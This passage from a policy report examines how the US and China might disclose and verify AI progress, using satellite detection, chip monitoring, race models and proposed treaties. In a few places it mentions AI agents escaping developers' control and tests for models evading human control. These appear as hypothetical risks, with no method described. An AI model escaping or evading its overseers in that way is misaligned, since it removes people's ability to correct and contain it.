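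A rival can also see large data centers, but not small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find sites using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-class chips. Sites of that size need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

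Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide a data center. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret sites with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. Horinger, one of China's largest known AI data centers, is within that range. A hidden site running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, with the 16-bit numbers common in training, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month with the capacity of 100,000 H100s, or in nearly ten months with the capacity of 10,000. Less precise 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both times.

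Researchers have used sales records to trace nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that most of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

A government that finds a hidden site this way may be reluctant to reveal it. Coe and Vaynman note that publishing evidence of cheating can show the cheater how it was caught, which makes the next violation harder to detect.

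### Monitoring chips and data centers

On-site inspection is the most familiar way to learn what is inside a data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as "currently deployable", but says it takes many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It is not yet feasible to carry out the most demanding kind of audit, which involves short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

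Less intrusive checks could confirm where chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours directed by a remote auditor and a newer method that measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 200 kilometers from the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

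Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is being used for. To check its use, Koopmanschap and Barten list tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. In a repeat run, inspectors would redo part of a declared training run and check whether they got the same result. A match would be strong evidence that the developer had described that work truthfully. But the inspectors would need the developer's code and data, which are among the things that would most help a rival imitate the work.

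All these methods cover only chips that the inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers in a small secret data center could still discover better training methods. Monitoring would make it harder to use those methods at the largest sites, where they would have the greatest effect. If the two governments exchanged notices of large training runs, monitoring could show that a developer had announced every such run at its declared sites, but it could not rule out runs at undeclared ones.

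### Hardware that proves one fact

Rivals can sometimes design a check that reveals only what they have agreed to show. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allowed observation flights over rivals' territory with certified sensors whose resolution the parties had fixed in advance.

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores a similar idea for AI chips. A small security processor, sealed in with the chip, would track the chip's work and could certify limited facts about it. An American company might prove to Chinese officials that no training run at a site had exceeded 10²⁶ operations, without showing them its methods, data or customers.

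Each side may distrust a processor built by the other. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and Chinese officials would fear a similar weakness in an American-made processor. The two sides could design the processor together and justify every choice. Alternatively, they could install two processors, one made by each side, and have the device lock itself if their outputs differ. Each side could also add its own tamper-proof casing.

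Both sides would then watch production and test random samples. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but less than a 10 percent chance if there were only 100. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch a saboteur hiding a large training run, which would take many devices, than one stealing a model, which might take only one.

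This technology could take several years to develop, according to an estimate cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Researchers are also trying to remove the need for a processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) studies how to record fingerprints, short codes that identify data without revealing it, for everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. Many such schemes rely on cryptography, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 may make governments hesitate to accept them until they know which algorithms are safe.

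Even perfect hardware could not prove the limits of a model's abilities. It might certify that a particular model gave certain answers on a test, but not that the model performed as well as it could or that better tools would not have improved its results.

### Intentions, which no inspection shows

Even if Chinese inspectors could verify every American chip, training run and test score, they would not know what the United States would do with a much stronger model. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such a model to threaten their survival.

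A government loses nothing by making a promise, so the paper considers four ways to attach a loss to one. Suppose exploiting a decisive lead would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one.

- **Sunk costs** are paid at once, whatever happens later. If Washington spent 100 to show good faith, Beijing would learn nothing, because an aggressive government would gladly pay 100 to avoid an attack while it built up a lead worth 1,000.
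- **Installment costs** are paid over time, again whatever happens. They fail for the same reason.
- **Tying hands** means accepting a penalty for breaking a promise, such as a loss of reputation. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.
- **Reducible costs** are paid now and recovered later by keeping the promise. Washington could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. The paper considers this among the more promising options, but the assets would have to be worth more than 1,000, and whoever held them would have to be safe from American pressure.

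A decisive lead makes these signals harder to believe. The gains from breaking a promise could grow to outweigh even penalties that now seem large. The government that made the promise may also change, through an election or because power alters its leaders' aims. Regular diplomacy helps a little with such changes, since it gives rivals fresh evidence about whoever is in office.

Washington could instead try to make its own aggression impossible, which the paper calls a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build models that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can easily undo such training. A model that refused to attack anyone might still invent technologies that others could use as weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse.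 Beijing would also need to know that secret data centers held no other models, and neither satellites nor chip monitoring can establish that.

Washington can reassure Beijing more easily if Beijing is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose Chinese leaders would consider a preventive attack if they put the risk to their country's survival above 8 percent. If they see a 20 percent chance that the United States will gain the advantage, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it against them, the risk is 10 percent. Signals that lowered the 50 percent to 35 would reduce the risk to 7 percent, and would need to remain credible only until China expected to catch up. If Chinese leaders were certain the United States would gain the advantage, the same signals would leave the risk at 35 percent.

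## How disclosure changes the race

A rival that believes a disclosure may still respond by taking more risks. Suppose Chinese officials learned that an American developer was three months ahead. They might decide that China could not catch up and let its developers test their models thoroughly, or decide that it could catch up if the developers skipped some tests. Researchers have modeled this choice since 2013, and their results differ because they assume different things about what decides the race and what the rival learns.

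### When knowing more raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

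Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | Risk at *e* = 1, µ = 2 | Risk at *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
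| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In the middle column, disclosure makes the race more dangerous. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If both numbers are public, the leader knows that the other team could overtake it by taking slightly less care over safety. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.75, because a team with a capability of 1.5 will probably win even with that much caution, and the risk would be 25 percent.

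Disclosure reduces risk when the gap in capability is large. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.5, a leader that knew both numbers could take every precaution, while one that knew only its own would still accept a 5 percent risk. Averaged over all possible pairs, though, disclosure increases risk, because it adds more in close races than it removes in lopsided ones. The last column is an exception, because public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than capability.

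The top row matters less today than it did in 2013, when Armstrong and colleagues thought it described AI research fairly well because nobody knew which approach would work. Companies that test their AI systems for months before release know a good deal about their own capabilities, so a disclosure now moves the race from the second row to the third. Teams in the race model choose only once and cannot make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

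### When luck can decide the race

In reality, the more capable side sometimes loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the earlier model but allows for luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, *m*, sets how much a small lead matters. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is 55 percent when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6 and 98 percent when *m* is 20. The earlier model corresponds to an infinite *m*.

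This change can reverse the result. In their main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when *m* is below 6. When the outcome depends heavily on luck, a state gains little by cutting corners even against a close rival, so learning that the rival is close does less harm. States that know only their own capability respond less to this change, because those with low capability still take risks in the hope of winning.

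Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will succeed, and high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one. By that reasoning, Washington and Beijing could compare their progress more safely while both were looking for a new method, but the exchange could become dangerous once each knew how to build the next model and expected whoever finished first to win.

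The danger also grows if the loser of the race can cause a disaster. In the basic model, only the winner can. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when the loser's tests also carry risk, both states invest less in safety, whatever they know about each other. This version fits AI better because an agent could escape from the second-best developer as well as the best.

### The missile gap and Sputnik

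In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by disclosing credible figures.

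A government that learns its rival is behind may not slow down, because by then its own program may have a large budget and powerful supporters. American officials learned in 1961 that they were ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles, yet by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000 of them. The Manhattan Project, which developed the first atomic bomb, also kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

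Accurate news of Sputnik sped up the space race. President Dwight Eisenhower had given the American satellite program a low priority because his government underestimated Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made the program urgent. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January. This case fits the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, but they chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it independently.

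### News of restraint and news of success

These models cover only what a state knows about its rival's capability. A state may care more about whether its rival is holding back from racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to race if the other races. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster likewise want to stop only if their rivals stop. When they cannot reliably see whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first. Proof that a rival had paused a training run could therefore make both sides safer, even if exchanging test scores would not.

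News of success can encourage racing because it shows that something is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and finds that certainty about the feasibility of superintelligence encourages them to race, while moderate doubt makes a joint pause rational in more cases. Announcing a large advance might remove that doubt even if the developer did not reveal how it was made.

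### A warning that hints at progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses a model of two companies to show that a safety warning can have the same effect. One developer finds proof that its AI system is dangerous, for instance that it can break into widely used software. The developer can publish a warning, which helps defenders fix the software, or keep quiet. The warning proves the danger but does not directly reveal how advanced the developer's research is. The other company then decides whether to keep to its schedule or speed up, for example by starting a training run early.

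The competitor has two reactions to a warning. The confirmed danger makes speeding up less attractive, because an accident would hurt both companies. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the warning also suggests that the developer has reached a milestone and that the competitor should catch up while it can. The model uses these symbols:

- **q** is the probability that a developer with a dangerous finding is advanced.
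- **u** is how likely the competitor must think this is before speeding up pays.
- **K_H** and **K_L** are the developer's losses if the competitor speeds up. K_H applies to an advanced developer and is larger, because that developer has a lead to lose.
- **b** is the developer's gain from warning, which includes protection against a shared accident and any outside reward.
- **C** is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. The actual cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C.
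- **x** is the probability that the competitor speeds up after a warning.

If q is no higher than u, the competitor never speeds up. If q is higher, the outcome depends on a threshold for b:

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

When b is below the threshold b†, the competitor speeds up with probability x = b/b†. At or above the threshold, it always speeds up. An advanced developer warns if the cost of warning is less than b − K_H x, and a less advanced one warns if the cost is less than b − K_L x. Because K_H is larger than K_L, advanced developers stay silent more often.

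With q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_L = 1, K_H = 2 and C = 10, which are simpler values than Ding's, the threshold is 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4. If b is 2, the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings. Out of 1,000 dangerous findings, advanced developers have 600 and disclose 60, while other developers have 400 and also disclose 60. Developers therefore disclose 12 percent of the findings, and half of the warnings come from advanced developers.

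The competitor must speed up after some warnings but not all. If it never sped up, advanced developers would warn as often as the others and send 60 percent of the warnings, which is above u, so the competitor would benefit from speeding up. If it always sped up, advanced developers would lose at least as much as they gained by warning, so all the warnings would come from the others and the competitor would have no reason to speed up. At x = 0.5, half the warnings come from advanced developers, and the competitor gains nothing by changing its behavior.

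Now suppose that a government rewards warnings and raises b to 3. Developers disclose 18 percent of their dangerous findings, and the competitor speeds up after three quarters of the warnings. Advanced developers still send half of them, so the competitor's belief about the sender stays at 0.5. An official who counted warnings would see 50 percent more of them, with no change in who sent them, and might call the policy a success. But the number of accelerations would have risen from 60 to 135. (If competitors differ in how costly they find it to speed up, the belief rises a little, but the basic result holds.)

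### When a warning still makes accidents less likely

Each warning also helps defenders, so more accelerations do not necessarily mean more accidents. In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and an acceleration raises it by 4. The table applies these figures to the example above.

| How developers report | Warnings per 1,000 dangerous findings | Accelerations | Change in expected accidents |
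|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntarily, with no outside reward (b = 0.75) | 45 | 8 | −1.0 |
| Voluntarily, b = 2 | 120 | 60 | −1.2 |
| Voluntarily, b = 3 | 180 | 135 | 0 |
| Voluntarily, b = 4 | 240 | 240 | +2.4 |
| Voluntarily, b = 2, with a confidential option | 184 | 15 | −4.7 |
| By law, in public | 1,000 | 1,000 | +10 |
| By law, in confidence | 1,000 | 0 | −22 |

If a developer's only gain from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it, voluntary warnings always make accidents less likely. Warning has a direct downside for the developer and may also shrink its lead, so it will warn only if the help to defenders outweighs the danger from a faster competitor. But under this condition, b is less than K_L in this example, and it is also possible that every developer stays silent for fear of provoking its competitor. Ding considers that second outcome fragile.

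Outside rewards can remove this guarantee. A small reward helps here, and accidents are fewest when the reward, b, is 1.5. When b is above 3, warnings do more harm than good. Good publicity is also a reward, and OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". The guarantee also fails if the competitor's haste endangers people whose losses the developer does not share.

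A confidential channel reduces the danger without silencing developers. Suppose a developer can warn defenders confidentially but reaches fewer of them that way, so the report lowers the risk by 2.2 points instead of 3 and is worth 1.8 to the developer instead of 2. Less advanced developers still warn in public. Advanced developers make 76 public warnings and 32 confidential reports. The competitor now speeds up after only 10 percent of public warnings, because if it did so more often, every advanced developer would report confidentially and a public warning would no longer suggest that the developer had a lead.

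The last two rows extend the example to reporting required by law. If developers had to publish every dangerous finding, the competitor would know that 60 percent came from advanced developers and would speed up every time. Accidents would increase only because, in this example, speeding up adds more risk than a warning removes. If each warning lowered the risk by 5 percentage points, the same law would prevent ten accidents per 1,000 findings. Mandatory confidential reporting leads to the fewest accidents, provided that nothing leaks and developers keep looking for dangers. Ding notes that a duty to report may change which tests companies run.

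### From two companies to two states

In this model the defenders and the competitor are different parties, but a rival state is both. If an American developer finds that its model can break into hospital networks, Chinese hospitals need the warning too. A confidential report to Washington would hide the developer's progress from Beijing but leave those hospitals exposed. Sending the report through the US–China alert channel would protect them but also give Beijing a hint of that progress.

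The rival that receives a warning may also be an attacker. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) is about advice from chatbots, but one of its examples applies here. A defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure. The defender can expect three quarters of its value if an adviser tells only her where it is, but half if the adviser tells both, the same as with no advice. Similarly, if an American company warned China about an unfixed flaw, the warning could help Chinese intelligence as much as it helped Chinese hospitals, and a warning from a Chinese company could give American agencies the same advantage.

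The condition that q must exceed u suggests that the safest warnings to exchange are those that reveal little about progress. If an agent escaped because engineers had set up a test badly, a mediocre model might have escaped too, so the rival would learn little about progress from the warning. It would learn much more from a warning that a model had broken a widely used cipher. The governments could therefore begin by disclosing accidents and hold back discoveries until they trusted each other more. They would lose some of the most valuable warnings but have less reason to regret joining.

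Even where the law requires companies to report to their own government, officials still choose what to tell the rival state. They would have more to lose from disclosure when the reported AI system was far ahead, so they might withhold those reports most often, as advanced developers do in the theoretical model. Only a rule that bound the governments themselves would prevent this.

Ding also assumes that the competitor can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage a lagging company, which could save its money for something else. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, similarly finds that when a lagging state is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate, the laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

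A state that fears for its survival may not give up quietly, and it has options that a company lacks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes sabotage and pre-emptive strikes among those options once the stakes are military, although he finds that shared risks such as misuse could still lead states to cooperate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. In Ding's model, the worst a competitor can do in response to a warning is speed up. If a rival state could respond by attacking a data center, a government would need a much larger benefit from disclosure to justify the risk.

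Military stakes also weaken the guarantee that unrewarded warnings make accidents less likely. That guarantee depends on both sides suffering from the same accident, and a government would have less reason to warn if an accident would mainly damage its rival's country. A government might also send a warning for a military purpose, such as showing off a cyber weapon to deter an attack. The military benefit would be an outside reward, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

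### How people and companies have reacted

There is little direct evidence on how disclosure changes the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people, in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. That risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

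The results did not support either of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. People made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. All the players could see what their opponents had done, so the experiment shows how people respond to a rival's unsafe choice when they know about it, but not whether they would have been more careful without that information.

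Simulation games put people in a more realistic setting. In RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence, players discuss a crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in the "Two Moonshots" scenario, players who believed the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage urged a more aggressive American response. This agrees with RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which a state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the advantage it expects from being first against the risk it perceives. A disclosure could affect both the expected advantage and the perceived risk. Such games are weaker evidence about secrecy itself, because the organizers decide what the players know about their rival.

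There is even less evidence from companies. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI expanded a program that gives trusted security experts access to its models. The program had been running since February, and giving defenders wider access does not show that OpenAI sped up training. Ding concludes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The announcement included test results as well as a warning, so even a clear reaction would not have shown that the warning alone caused it.

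In a better-documented case, OpenAI reported in September that it had begun a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors that someone else had made a breakthrough. This shows how quickly a leading developer can redirect its research when it hears that a rival has made progress. OpenAI did not necessarily become less careful, since work on a mathematical problem need not involve skipping safety tests. But it was reacting to a rumor, which suggests that a developer that keeps a dangerous finding secret may still provoke its competitors if word gets out, without having helped anyone defend against it.

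## Proposed systems of disclosure compared

Researchers have proposed several systems to replace today's scattered announcements with regular disclosure. Some would send information only to the developer's own government, while others would also send it to the rival state. All predate the alert channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026, and most cover far more than emergencies.

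### A clearing house in Washington

A researcher who finds a flaw in a computer program usually tells its maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before anyone publishes the details. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, would handle dangerous AI capabilities in much the same way. After interviewing 66 experts, they proposed a system with three roles:

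- **Finders** discover the capability. They include developers, hired evaluators, independent researchers and government testers.
- **A coordinator**, ideally a US government office, receives the reports, sorts them and passes on the important ones.
- **Defenders** act on them. They include federal agencies, other AI companies and firms that make DNA to order.

In one of the proposal's scenarios, a developer discovers partway through a training run that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result, and the developer tightens security around the model. Together, the agency and the developer use the model to find and fix flaws in American infrastructure. A year later, an adversary attacks with a similar model and achieves very little.

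A report would give the results of all tests for dangerous capabilities, the planned safeguards, and the computing power behind the model and where it is located. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because thieves could use them to build a competing system. O'Brien and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 reports a year, at first mostly from five to ten companies that test their models about once a quarter. They think 15 staff and $8 million a year would be enough. They want deadlines, penalties for missing or inaccurate reports, and a way to verify reports, but leave the details to Congress.

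Many of the experts thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Under a vague rule, a company might report everything to avoid liability, or keep quiet for fear that the law would not protect it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest grading capabilities as low, medium or high, but point out that one official might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more.

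Beijing would receive no information under this system, which gives defenders time by keeping adversaries unaware of a capability. O'Brien and colleagues left reporting in China and sharing across borders to later research. But an American government with such an office would at least know what information it was withholding.

### Talks without obligations

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) starts instead with what the two governments could tell each other now. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Officials would meet to discuss new threats and ways of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Experts outside government could discuss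 less sensitive matters.

Sheehan sets no timetable for these exchanges and assigns nobody to verify them. Neither side would be obliged to disclose anything, so there would be no penalty for withholding information. He would have American officials withdraw only if China treated safety as something to trade for access to chips.

Because testing techniques can also help a rival improve its models, Sheehan would share only those that mainly improve safety. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, and two officials could easily disagree about whether to share a real technique.

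He does not expect either side to take the other's word. If Chinese officials said they took a risk "very seriously", the Americans could not rely on it, but a long discussion would often show whether the officials had thought hard about the risk. This partly answers Fearon's problem, because expertise is hard to fake in front of experts. However, a government may understand a danger well and still decide to run the risk, and a government that had secretly built a dangerous model might send the best-informed experts.

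The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which came out shortly before the September talks, is more ambitious. It would use disclosure to prepare the two countries to slow AI development if necessary, an idea that employees of AI companies had raised in their July letter. American officials would open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions from the Chinese delegation. The two sides would then work toward five results:

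1. an emergency line for urgent safety concerns;
2. a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI;
3. a working group in which each side explains how it uses tests and restrictions to control the pace of development;
4. a declaration that both countries will publish their latest research on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) and on keeping models under control;
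5. a joint statement by the two presidents.

The governments at the September summit agreed to set up a line and continue the dialogue, but they published no definition of a threat. The idea of a definition came from a post by Chinese state television, which wanted the talks to separate security threats from ordinary technological competition. The post also demanded that Washington first investigate American companies and subject them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers this demand mostly met, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. It also criticizes the Trump administration for keeping the federal framework for these models secret.

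The center proposes that the United States publish its alignment and control research even if China does not reciprocate. Chinese developers could use the research to make their models safer, which would also protect Americans. Publishing this research is the only part of the plan that doesn't depend on Beijing's good faith, and Chinese researchers could test the methods themselves. But they would learn little from the papers about what the newest American models can do.

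### An allied project that reports to its rivals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes changing who holds the information. The United States and allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands would train frontier models jointly with private companies. If the project went well, it would eventually take over most or all of the largest training runs. China could not join, because Belfield considers the risk of espionage too high, but in its last phase the project would share information with rivals and might admit inspectors.

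The partners would need much of this information themselves, including when a training run was due to start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and what data it would use. They would also expect a risk assessment before training and tests before release. The project could send Beijing redacted versions of the same documents. Belfield does not say how often it would do so, or what would happen if it left something out.

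He argues that a joint project would be less frightening than a purely American one, because Washington would find it hard to hide a training run from its partners or persuade them to support a surprise attack. But he expects the US government to make the decisions and only inform or consult the others. Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that allies with so little power would be told everything or could restrain Washington.

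The project would also extend the restrictions that keep advanced chips out of China, so Beijing might feel threatened by the institution meant to reassure it. Belfield says much more about what the allies could tell China than about what China would tell them. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

### From declarations to inspections

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an eventual ban on large training runs. An appendix describes how the United States and China might reach such a ban, as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

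In the first stage, the two governments would make limited declarations about their chips and AI research. In the second, each would send the other a confidential annual report on its most consequential AI systems. The report would cover what each system is for, what it can do, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centers, but not model weights or algorithms. The governments would also announce large training runs and releases in advance. They would not negotiate limits or try out ways to verify them until the third stage.

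A yearly report would soon be out of date. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, the computing capacity of the largest single site would more than triple between reports. Each side would learn about new training runs sooner from the advance notices, but the notices would not show how a developer was using a model it already had.

The final agreement would be much stricter. An international technical body would collect declarations and inspection results and pass them all to Washington and Beijing. Whistleblowers could seek asylum abroad. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors could visit suspicious sites up to 20 times a year in each country, and the host would have to let them in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Violators could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks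 on their AI facilities.

The draft's inspection rules have a gap that would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites. Every such inspection needs the consent of all members of an executive council, and these two states would be the first members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modelled, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its own council vote to stop it.

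### Reports to everyone

Companies can already report publicly through the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7 countries agreed on this code for developers of advanced AI in 2023. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organizations answer standard questions about the code's 11 actions, including how they manage risks and report incidents. The OECD publishes the answers and invites yearly updates. It does not certify the answers, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes, and an organization that stops reporting faces no penalty.

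The first round in 2025 brought in 25 reports. The number of organizations with published reports was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD introduced a simpler version, designed partly for small companies, and more than 50 organizations pledged to use it. The OECD's list (2026) included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transit operator and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which had pledged to join the first round, were not on the new list but could still report later. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

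China takes part in the United Nations' work on AI. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A scientific panel of 40 independent experts presented a report there. Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, spoke about managing AI and making it reliable, Xinhua reported in Chinese. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

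The United Nations (2026) describes the dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Developers and governments do not have to report anything to it. The panel could help rivals agree on definitions of terms such as "incident", but it cannot require a company to reveal an unreleased model.

### What a departing state keeps

When a state leaves an arms-control treaty, it and its former partners can resume building the banned weapons, but they cannot take back the information they have shared. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, each side kept twelve years of the other's data.

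In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found that they mostly set rules for a single state's withdrawal rather than conditions for ending the whole treaty. For a limit on AI training, he recommends a term of five years, with withdrawal allowed in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider was catching up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. Neither proposal sets a rule for information that the parties have already shared.

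The length of the notice period for withdrawal affects disclosure too. If governments exchanged reports every year, a state that gave 12 months' notice would receive one more report before it left. With four months' notice, the chance of a report falling due in that time would be only about one in three. A long notice period gives the remaining parties more time to prepare, but it also requires them to keep informing a state that may soon be racing against them.

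Some information soon loses its value, so sharing it does less harm if the agreement later ends. A test score means little once the developer has replaced the model, and a software flaw is useless to an attacker once everyone has fixed it. A training method, by contrast, can help a rival for years. The location of a data center also stays useful, although satellites can find the large ones anyway. Governments unsure how long an agreement will last therefore have good reason to start with information that goes out of date quickly.

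The parties could also agree that confidentiality continues after withdrawal, as it often does in commercial contracts. The institute's draft cites two precedents. Intelligence services commonly follow a "third party rule", under which the recipient of a secret may not pass it on without the sender's permission, and IAEA staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. A continuing duty of confidentiality might keep a departing state from giving the information to another country, but its military planners would still know what they had read.

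### The proposals against the five tests

The table applies the five tests from the section on arms control to each proposal. The staged agreement has two rows because its early exchanges are voluntary, but the final agreement would be binding.

| Proposal | Agreed count or event | By rule | Reaches the rival | Rival can check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National clearing house | Partly: standards still to be written | Yes, for developers | No | No | Yes, penalties at home |
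| Parallel safety work | No | No | Yes | Partly: experts can judge each other's knowledge | No |
| Disclosure to support pacing | Partly: a definition of "genuine security threat" | No | Yes | Partly: published research only | No |
| Allied project | Partly: training runs and tests | Not specified | Yes, in redacted form | Partly: perhaps through inspections | Not specified |
| Staged agreement, early exchanges | Yes, for data centers and large training runs | No | Yes | Partly: satellites | Loss of the other side's data |
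| Staged agreement, final form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a state blocks inspections | Yes, from sanctions to force |
| Hiroshima reports | Partly: standard questions | No | Yes, in public | No | No |
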